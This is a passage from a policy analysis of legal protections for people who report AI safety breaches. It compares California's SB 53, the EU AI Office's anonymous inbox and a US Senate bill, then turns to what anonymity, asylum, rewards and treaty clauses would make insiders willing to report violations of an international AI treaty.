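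Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This resembles the route to the board that Sarbanes-Oxley created. However, a safety team may be small enough for managers to guess who wrote a report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

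SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to look for dangerous behavior in models. It also doesn't explicitly protect people who go to the press. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, but that is at most 0.002% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so a lawsuit by the employee is a bigger threat.

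### The EU's anonymous inbox

The European Commission opened a reporting channel for AI in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of the companies it supervises can use the channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can upload documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Customers and other outsiders have to use a separate complaints tool, which isn't anonymous.

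The European Commission opened its inbox for reports of AI Act breaches about eight months before legal protection for the people using it was due. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the EU's whistleblower directive would protect them. Before then, anonymity was the main defense for anyone whose report didn't also concern an area the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that the Commission acknowledged this gap and emphasized the tool's encryption.

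The AI Office can keep a whistleblower's name secret and investigate the company, but it can't give her job back if she is fired. She has to seek that under the law of the country where she works, and remedies have been the weakest part of those national laws.

### A hidden test result

Suppose a large developer tests a new model and finds that it can give an amateur expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway and publishes a report saying the tests raised no serious concerns. A software engineer on the product team, who has no safety duties, comes across the real result.

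In California, the engineer is probably protected. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So she can report a breach of law to the attorney general, or to a manager with authority over her, even if she isn't a covered employee. She is protected even if she is wrong about the test, as long as her belief was reasonable. The company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for the false statement.

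If she finds the result a month before release, her position is weaker. The company has published nothing, so it has made no false statement, and its duty to publish the results hasn't begun. She may know of a danger without knowing of any breach. A colleague on the biological safety team could report the danger, but she would need a court to read "covered employee" broadly. She might have another argument if the company was already using the model internally, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

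She may also mistake a lawful redaction for a violation. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe in general terms what they removed and why. Leaving out a test result could therefore be lawful, but falsely stating that the tests found nothing serious would not be.

Suppose that the engineer works in the company's Paris office. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission can fine those that give it misleading information. Hiding the result would probably breach these duties, and she could send the evidence to the AI Office anonymously. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, which could help her if she reports before the model is released. She doesn't need to be on the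 safety team to report, and a contractor would have the same right.

If the company identified and fired her, she would have to go to a French court. A colleague in San Francisco could probably use the same EU inbox but would get no help from that court.

California and the EU differ most when both the regulator and the company do nothing. In France, the engineer could then go public and keep her protection if she had first reported to an authority and met the directive's other conditions. California's SB 53 would not protect her for telling a newspaper, even if the danger were imminent.

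### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply nationwide and to companies of any size. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would also protect reports of a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

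In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), two advocacy groups urge Congress to delete the bill's "appropriately respond" condition. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could cite almost any response as a defense. This may overstate the burden, since the bill also protects people who reasonably but wrongly believe there was a violation. But it would probably take years of litigation to establish what counts as an appropriate response.

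The analysis also finds that the bill leaves out many outside evaluators, who test models before release. The bill counts someone as an employer only if they pay for the work, and evaluators often work through unpaid partnerships with AI companies. Foreign employees have another reason to stay silent, since losing their job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues want the ban on retaliation to explicitly cover immigration status.

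Gitau and colleagues praise the bill's deadline for going to court, which they read as at least six years. But an employee would first have to complain to the Labor Department and wait up to 180 days for a decision. The bill takes its procedures for those complaints from the airline whistleblower statute, which allows only 90 days to file. Unless Congress makes clear that this limit doesn't apply, many people could lose their claims by filing too late, as early Sarbanes-Oxley claimants did.

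The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's bill tracker (*S. 1792*). That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate's version had stalled, according to the news site MeriTalk. Separate talks between the parties on AI safety had also stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

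A new federal law could also weaken California's. The Great American AI Act, drafted by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, contains its own whistleblower protections but would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protections survived.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The deadlines announced in December concern internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls. Those standards, due by the end of January 2027, could include protection for staff who report, but a voluntary commitment wouldn't normally give a dismissed employee a right to sue.

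### Exit agreements and company promises

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees it would not take back their equity and released most of them from their promises not to criticize it. LawAI credits the controversy with helping to persuade lawmakers that AI employees needed new protection.

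A ban on dismissal would have done little for Kokotajlo, who had already left. Most of what he stood to lose from retaliation, L in the earlier model, was his equity. The federal bill offers double back pay, so someone who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for a year would receive $800,000 plus interest, less than half of Kokotajlo's potential loss. A court might add the equity as damages, but Sayidali and colleagues warn that it might also treat shares in a private company as too speculative to value. They want Congress to name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation.

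Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are invalid, because employees don't know that they are. The federal bill would make such agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers but would not punish companies for writing them. For securities violations, an SEC rule goes further by making it illegal to impede someone from contacting the agency, including through such an agreement. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in fiscal 2024, one of which led to an $18 million penalty.

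California already has a similar but narrower ban for AI companies. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from even making a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. By itself, the law would not stop a company from asking a departing researcher to promise never to criticize it in public, as OpenAI asked Kokotajlo to do.

Companies have also made their own promises. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, bans retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. In its safety policy of the same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, and that non-disparagement agreements would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. The second promise goes further than SB 53. But in the experiment on promises of protection, the promises mainly encouraged people who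 already trusted the company, and the employees who most need protection may be those who don't trust it.

### Is anyone using these protections?

Neither California nor the AI Office appears to have published figures on the reports it has received. Beginning in January 2027, California's attorney general must produce anonymized yearly totals, but these will include only reports that covered employees make under SB 53 and that the attorney general has reviewed. If the engineer in the example used the general whistleblower statute instead, her report might not be counted. Reports made through companies' internal channels go to directors and are not made public.

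Even complete totals would be hard to interpret, because so few people work on AI safety. Suppose 2,000 employees are covered, and 20 of them see a reportable danger each year. If the law raised the reporting rate from 30% to 50%, reports would rise from six to ten a year, a change that could easily happen by chance.

Anonymous surveys of staff would be more informative, especially if they asked whether people knew which dangers they could report and whether they trusted the reporting channels. There is little public evidence on either question. The 13 people who signed the 2024 letter felt unprotected, but they were not a random sample, and they wrote before any of these AI laws took effect. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praises SB 53 for requiring companies to tell employees about their rights. However, the requirement applies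 only to covered employees, so the product engineer might never learn that she could report a false safety statement.

Outsiders can tell little about retaliation from individual cases. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of silencing, but the public facts don't establish why she lost her job. SB 53 may not have helped her, because harm to children from a chatbot would rarely meet its definition of catastrophic risk. She would probably have needed to report a breach of law instead.

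Resignations are easier to see, but they are weak evidence of whether these laws work. An employee who resigns and then warns the public has usually not made a protected disclosure under American law, and she no longer has a job for the law to protect. She may have resigned because she distrusted the official channels, or because she wanted to influence public debate, which a confidential report can't do. She may also have reported internally first, without anyone outside the company knowing.

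## What protection would encourage insiders to report a breach of an AI treaty?

The protection insiders need depends on who is breaking the treaty. If a company is hiding a breach from a government that wants to enforce the rules, strong domestic protection could persuade more of its employees to report. If the government itself is breaking the treaty, a right to sue in its courts gives an insider almost no protection. Insiders then need protection that the government can't take away, mainly secrecy about who reported and a way out of the country. No treaty yet limits how far countries may develop AI, so the evidence for these protections is largely about companies and civil servants.

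### Company breaches and government breaches

An AI treaty would be a binding agreement between states that limits AI development or sets conditions on it. Suppose one caps the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and an engineer finds that her company is using undeclared chips to exceed the cap. Her government wants to know, because other countries will blame it for the breach. The government can send inspectors quickly, its prosecutors have no reason to pursue her, and its courts can make the company pay her.

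The witness in the earlier examples faced a 36% chance of losing $300,000, an expected cost of $108,000. Suppose that interim relief and quick compensation let her recover half of her loss, and that fear of inspectors lowers the chance of retaliation to 25%. Her expected cost would then be 0.25 × $150,000, or $37,500, about 65% less. Few existing laws reduce the expected cost by nearly this much, but a government that wanted these reports could write one that did.

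But a willing government may become unwilling if the company is the country's best hope in AI, or if the government fears penalties for telling other countries what it has found. A treaty could ease that fear by providing leniency for governments that uncover and disclose a company's breach themselves.

Now suppose that the government is training a forbidden model at a military site, and the engineer works there. Prison worries her more than lost wages, so years of freedom are a better unit than dollars. She would give up ten years to stop the project (B), and she thinks a report has a 30% chance of stopping it (q), so the left side of the model is 3. She puts the chance that the government identifies and imprisons her at 60%, and her loss at twenty years. The right side is 12, and she keeps quiet. (These numbers are all invented.)

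An anti-retaliation statute would barely change her decision. Even if it offered compensation she valued at ten years, she might see only a 2% chance that a court would award it against the government. S would then be 0.2 years, and her expected loss would fall from 12 years to 11.9.

| | Expected benefit, qB + R | Expected loss, r(L − S) | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 | 12 | No |
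| Domestic statute | 3 | 11.9 | No |
| Half the chance of identification | 3 | 6 | No |
| Escape route | 3 | 4.8 | No |
| Half the chance of identification and an escape route | 3 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Half the chance of identification and a 70% chance of stopping the project | 7 | 6 | Yes |

Halving the chance of identification removes fifty times as much of her expected loss as the statute does, but it isn't enough by itself, because the chance would have to fall below 15%. The escape route is assumed to give her a 75% chance of getting abroad in time if the government comes after her, and exile is counted as a loss equivalent to four years. Her average loss is then 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 20, or eight years. In the last row she reports without any escape route, because inspectors are likely enough to act on her report that the risk is worth taking.

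### What AI verification proposals include

Researchers who study how to check compliance with an AI treaty usually give whistleblowers a role. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments offer rewards for verified information, anonymous channels, legal support, job protection and cooperation on protecting people across borders. They group whistleblowing with satellite images as a method that doesn't need the suspected country's consent. A foreign government can offer a reward without that consent, but job protection depends on the suspected country's courts. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a determined government could stop employees from contacting a foreign authority, so they suggest regular interviews.

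In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programs "likely a key part" of verification. They estimate that a program with asylum guarantees and channels that withstand intense state surveillance would take less than a year of work. They treat political will as a separate obstacle.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) informally ranks whistleblowers first among methods for finding covert projects. One reason is that forbidden research may leave little that satellites can detect. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

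*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) contains the most detailed plan. Ordinary tools for secure communication don't help someone whose computer the government has hacked or whose desk is on camera. Each developer would therefore have to regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifying side had secured. Every visit could last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long she stayed. Inside, an employee could read her employer's declarations on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. She might recognize a false declaration without knowing what it was meant to hide, for example if it listed chips as idle in a month when her team was using them.

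A developer could keep its best-informed people away from these visits or send impostors, though the impostors might report the deception too. Some companies in the supply chain also have around 100,000 employees, so only the most relevant employees could make the visits.

A breach is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 insiders had an independent 1% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. With 20 insiders, it would be 18%. Protection that raised each person's chance from 1% to 5% would raise the chance of a report from the group of 20 to 64%. The true figures are probably lower, because governments pick people for loyalty and each insider may wait for another to speak.

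These teams could shrink further if AI systems do more of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train such systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but would then be another potential human witness.

Several of these proposals cite the SEC's reward program as a precedent. The program shows that people will report companies to a government that pays them and enforces the law, which is good evidence about breaches by companies but weak evidence about breaches by governments. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* is more relevant to government breaches, since 43% of its cases involved government bodies. But the cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, most of them American, so they can't show how many people in a similar position kept quiet.

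### Citizens as nuclear inspectors

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and later campaigned for disarmament. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) proposed that whole communities, not just expert inspectors, help check that countries kept a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Experts could verify cuts to large arsenals, but in a disarmed world a country could gain a lot by hiding a few bombs, and experts might miss them. Under his proposal, citizens would therefore have a right and a duty to report violations to an international authority, and the law would protect them when they did. The same reasoning applies to AI, since a small secret project matters more once everyone else has stopped.

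A group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts wrote this idea into a draft treaty, the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention. Costa Rica submitted it to the United Nations in 1997, and Costa Rica and Malaysia later sent an updated version, which appears in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008). Governments have not adopted it. In 2017, countries adopted a different treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it has no comparable protection for people who report breaches, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

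Later work on citizen verification moved towards information that outsiders can collect. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* explores social media analysis and commercial satellite images. These methods put fewer people at risk but reveal less about what happens inside a building. Bansak (2012) mentions formal whistleblowing systems as an option but finds it hard to be "completely sanguine" about citizen verification in general.

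The closest AI equivalent to the Model Convention is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban the development of AI capable of destroying humanity, along with much of the research leading to it. According to its commentary, neither the main nuclear treaty nor the inspections that support it protect an informant from their own government.

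| | Model Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A duty that overrides secrecy laws | Protected, with no duty in the whistleblower clauses |
| Confidentiality | Clause in brackets, so not settled | Confidential and optionally anonymous channels |
| Prosecution for reporting | Banned | Banned |
| Asylum | In every other member country | For whistleblowers and their families |
| Payment | Clause in brackets | Mentioned only in the commentary |
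| Appeal to the treaty body | Yes, and its decision is final | Not in the whistleblower clauses |
| Main council | 44 countries, usually deciding by two-thirds | Initially the United States and China, deciding by consensus |

### Hiding who reported

Concealing names can prevent punishment, whereas most other protections only compensate for it. US federal employees' average risk of reprisal seems to have fallen after 1992 mainly because agencies identified fewer of the people who reported. We can only infer that secrecy would work as well in a weapons laboratory, where a security service would search for the person who reported. In the Hamburg experiment, anonymity alone had no significant effect on reporting. Four people in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Both had leaked American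 secrets.

The treaty agency's staff, including any from the accused country, would have to keep this promise. The MIRI draft requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. But it also requires that body to give the United States and China all the information it receives. Read literally, this second requirement would oblige the body to give China the name of a Chinese engineer who had reported a Chinese violation.

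Negotiators could exempt whistleblowers' names from the sharing rule. Letting people report anonymously would be safer still, since the agency can't leak a name it doesn't have. The EU's AI inbox already lets investigators question someone who stays anonymous.

The contents of a report can still reveal who wrote it. If only four people know where a hidden data center is, a surprise inspection there leaves the government with four suspects. Inspectors could disguise the source by visiting several sites at once, but this would cost more. The government might also set up a fake reporting channel to catch whistleblowers. Routine visits to a known building would reduce this risk, because employees would be sure whom they were talking to.

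### A promise not to prosecute

Vanunu and Mirzayanov both faced secrecy charges, so protecting insiders from being fired would not be enough. The Model Convention forbids countries from arresting, prosecuting or trying anyone for giving the agency information about a suspected violation.

This could be valuable when a company breaches the treaty. The government wants the report, so it has a reason to keep its promise, and the engineer would no longer need to fear prosecution for taking trade secrets. The MIRI draft also voids any confidentiality agreement that would stop her from reporting.

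If a government breached the treaty, the engineer who reported it would depend on that same government to keep its promise not to retaliate. It could charge her with an unrelated crime, such as tax evasion, or try her in secret. The Model Convention lets her appeal to the agency, but the agency can't release her from prison. The government could also leave the treaty. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, but its withdrawal clause doesn't protect people who have already reported.

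There seems to be no direct evidence on whether such a promise would encourage anyone to report a treaty violation. If a government broke the treaty, the promise's most reliable effect would probably be to give other countries a legal reason to refuse to extradite the whistleblower.

### A way out of the country

Other governments can keep a promise of asylum no matter what the accused government does. Under the MIRI draft, they would offer protection to whistleblowers and their families, issue travel documents and coordinate safe transit. Its commentary suggests that refugee law may need a supplement to make clear that punishment for reporting an AI violation counts as persecution. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* also proposes S visas, which the United States can give to useful informants.

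A 1992 American law provides some precedent for admitting people with dangerous knowledge. It offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states, including those with expertise in nuclear, chemical or biological fields. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so the law doesn't show that a country can get such people out past a hostile government.

A promise of relocation is most likely to fail when insiders try to get their families out of the country. A government can confiscate passports or keep a child at home whenever an engineer travels. UN inspectors had permission to take Iraqi scientists abroad in 2002 and took none. An engineer who disappears also reveals who made the report, so relocation works best as a last resort for someone who hopes to stay anonymous.

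The engineer could instead leave first and report from abroad. In the numerical example, she would then be certain to lose the equivalent of four years through exile. That is more than the three she gains when a report has a 30% chance of stopping the project, but less than the seven she gains at 70%. So even someone with a safe route out may stay silent if she doubts that the agency will act. The host country would also have to support her for years, even if the government changed or relations with her home country improved.

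### Income and rewards

American workers sent regulators more safety complaints after unemployment benefits rose. This is good evidence that money people can get without suing encourages them to report when their main risk is being fired. We can only infer that it would also encourage AI engineers, who earn much more and whose evidence is harder to check.

A treaty fund could pay an engineer her former salary once she had lost her job and the agency had found her report credible, without making her prove why she lost it. The nearest precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Member countries would have to keep paying into the fund, and it might run short after a few large cases. If a government broke the treaty, payments to someone still in that country could expose her, so the fund would mainly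 support people who had escaped.

When a company breaches the treaty, rewards are the provision with the best evidence behind them. When American courts raised the expected reward for exposing fraud against the government, whistleblowers filed about 7% more lawsuits. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* argues for paying AI whistleblowers a larger share of the penalty than the SEC's 10% to 30%, because they may be giving up very lucrative careers. It also recommends keeping the reward below the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the rules together, report it and split the profit.

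Rewards are less suited to breaches by governments. The SEC pays its rewards out of the penalties it collects, but a country that violates a treaty may pay no fine, in which case other members would have to fund the reward. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. R in the model then depends on q. A $10 million reward with a 30% chance of confirmation is worth $3 million on average, and nothing if the accused government can keep inspectors out.

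Governments may also see rewards as paying citizens to defect, as the MIRI draft's commentary warns. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the 30 case studies seem to have had moral motives, and at least 17% hoped for money from outside their organization. But only four used procedures that could have paid a reward, so the figures don't show that money matters little.

### Penalties for governments that retaliate

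American workplaces became safer after courts banned retaliatory firing, and the ban seems to have worked better than statutes that didn't allow punitive damages. This suggests that large penalties deter employers. It is much less certain that they would deter governments, because courts can't seize a powerful country's assets as easily as a company's.

Under the MIRI draft, mistreating a whistleblower violates the treaty. The treaty's council could respond by demanding more monitoring, making the country give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. But the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so either could apparently block any finding against itself. Each could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites, which lowers q for insiders in the two countries that matter most.

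The Model Convention's 44-member council would usually need 30 votes to make a decision, and no single country could veto it. The council might still fail to act if enough members depended on the accused country for trade or security. It is also harder to persuade the United States and China to accept a large council.

Retaliation would also be hard to prove, because a government that jails an engineer could claim she stole money. The treaty could reverse the burden of proof, an approach borrowed from employment law. If someone on the interview list went to prison or stopped turning up, this would be presumed to be retaliation unless the government showed another cause. The rule would cover everyone on the list, so the agency wouldn't have to reveal who had reported. Nobody has tested such a rule between countries.

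### False and planted reports

Protection increased false reports in the laboratory, and an AI treaty would give people stronger reasons to make them. A rival government could plant a report to get inspectors into a military site. It might also use one to justify an attack, since the MIRI draft allows military action as a last resort when there is "credible evidence" of forbidden development.

Inspectors should treat a report as a reason to investigate, not as proof. They could first compare it with satellite images, electricity use and chip records. They should also be willing to check reports that are probably false. In the Hamburg game, investigating made sense only if more than two thirds of reports were true, but that threshold is lower when missing a violation does more harm. If missing a treaty violation does 100 times as much harm as an inspection, any report with more than a 1% chance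 of being true is worth checking.

Inspections can also expose unrelated secrets. The MIRI draft therefore limits surprise inspections to 20 a year in each country and requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant. A rival could still use up that limit with false reports, so the agency would need to rank the reports it receives. It could also withhold protection from people who knowingly lied. Both drafts would allow this if negotiators kept the Model Convention's bracketed words "in good faith". Military action should require evidence that doesn't come from the same informant.

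At least a third of the whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* seem to have held a grudge. Screening out people with bad motives would therefore lose many useful reports.

### Spies and dangerous knowledge

Governments will object that these clauses protect spies. The objection has some merit, because the MIRI draft covers people whether they report to the treaty body or to any member country. It would protect a Chinese engineer who told the CIA about undeclared chips, or an American who told Chinese intelligence about them.

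A narrower treaty could protect only reports to the international agency about a fixed list of violations. Someone who also sold missile designs could still go to prison for that. A spy might report a real violation as cover, but the other members would still learn about it. However, insiders might trust a foreign government more than a new agency, especially if they need rescuing.

A report could also spread the knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain. Baker and colleagues would let people describe a violation in general terms and say where to look, but not hand over models, data or code outside a secure system. That should be enough for many breaches, because construction workers, security guards, electricity suppliers and accountants can help reveal a hidden data center without knowing how the model works.

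Forbidden research is harder to report safely, because the best proof may be the forbidden algorithm itself. Inspectors could study it on site and tell the agency only whether it broke the rules. This would reduce the risk of the algorithm spreading but not remove it, because a few inspectors would still have to understand it.

### Would countries sign?

A government that guards its AI projects as military secrets has reason to refuse these clauses, but accepting them would give it a source of information about its rivals. Baker and colleagues think governments may see a formal whistleblower program as more legitimate than espionage and so be more willing to cooperate with it. Countries have accepted intrusive rules before. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site at short notice, and members cannot refuse, although Scher notes that no country has ever used this power.

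Leaders could also tell their own officials to report violations. As a precedent, Scher cites a 1973 order by the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, that all employees report activities outside the agency's legal charter. Those reports stayed inside the CIA, so the example shows only that a leader can order employees of a secret organization to report misconduct to their superiors, and ordering them to tell foreign inspectors would go much further.

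Negotiators could put the most contested protections in an optional protocol, an add-on that each country may join or refuse. The Model Convention handles compulsory dispute settlement this way. The countries most likely to cheat would also be the most likely to refuse, but the others could then concentrate their intelligence work on those that did.

Some protections don't require the accused country's signature. Any group of willing governments could set up a secure reporting channel, fund rewards and guarantee asylum to people from anywhere. Without a treaty, however, an engineer who used these protections would have no legal defense at home and would rely entirely on those governments to hide her name and get her family out.
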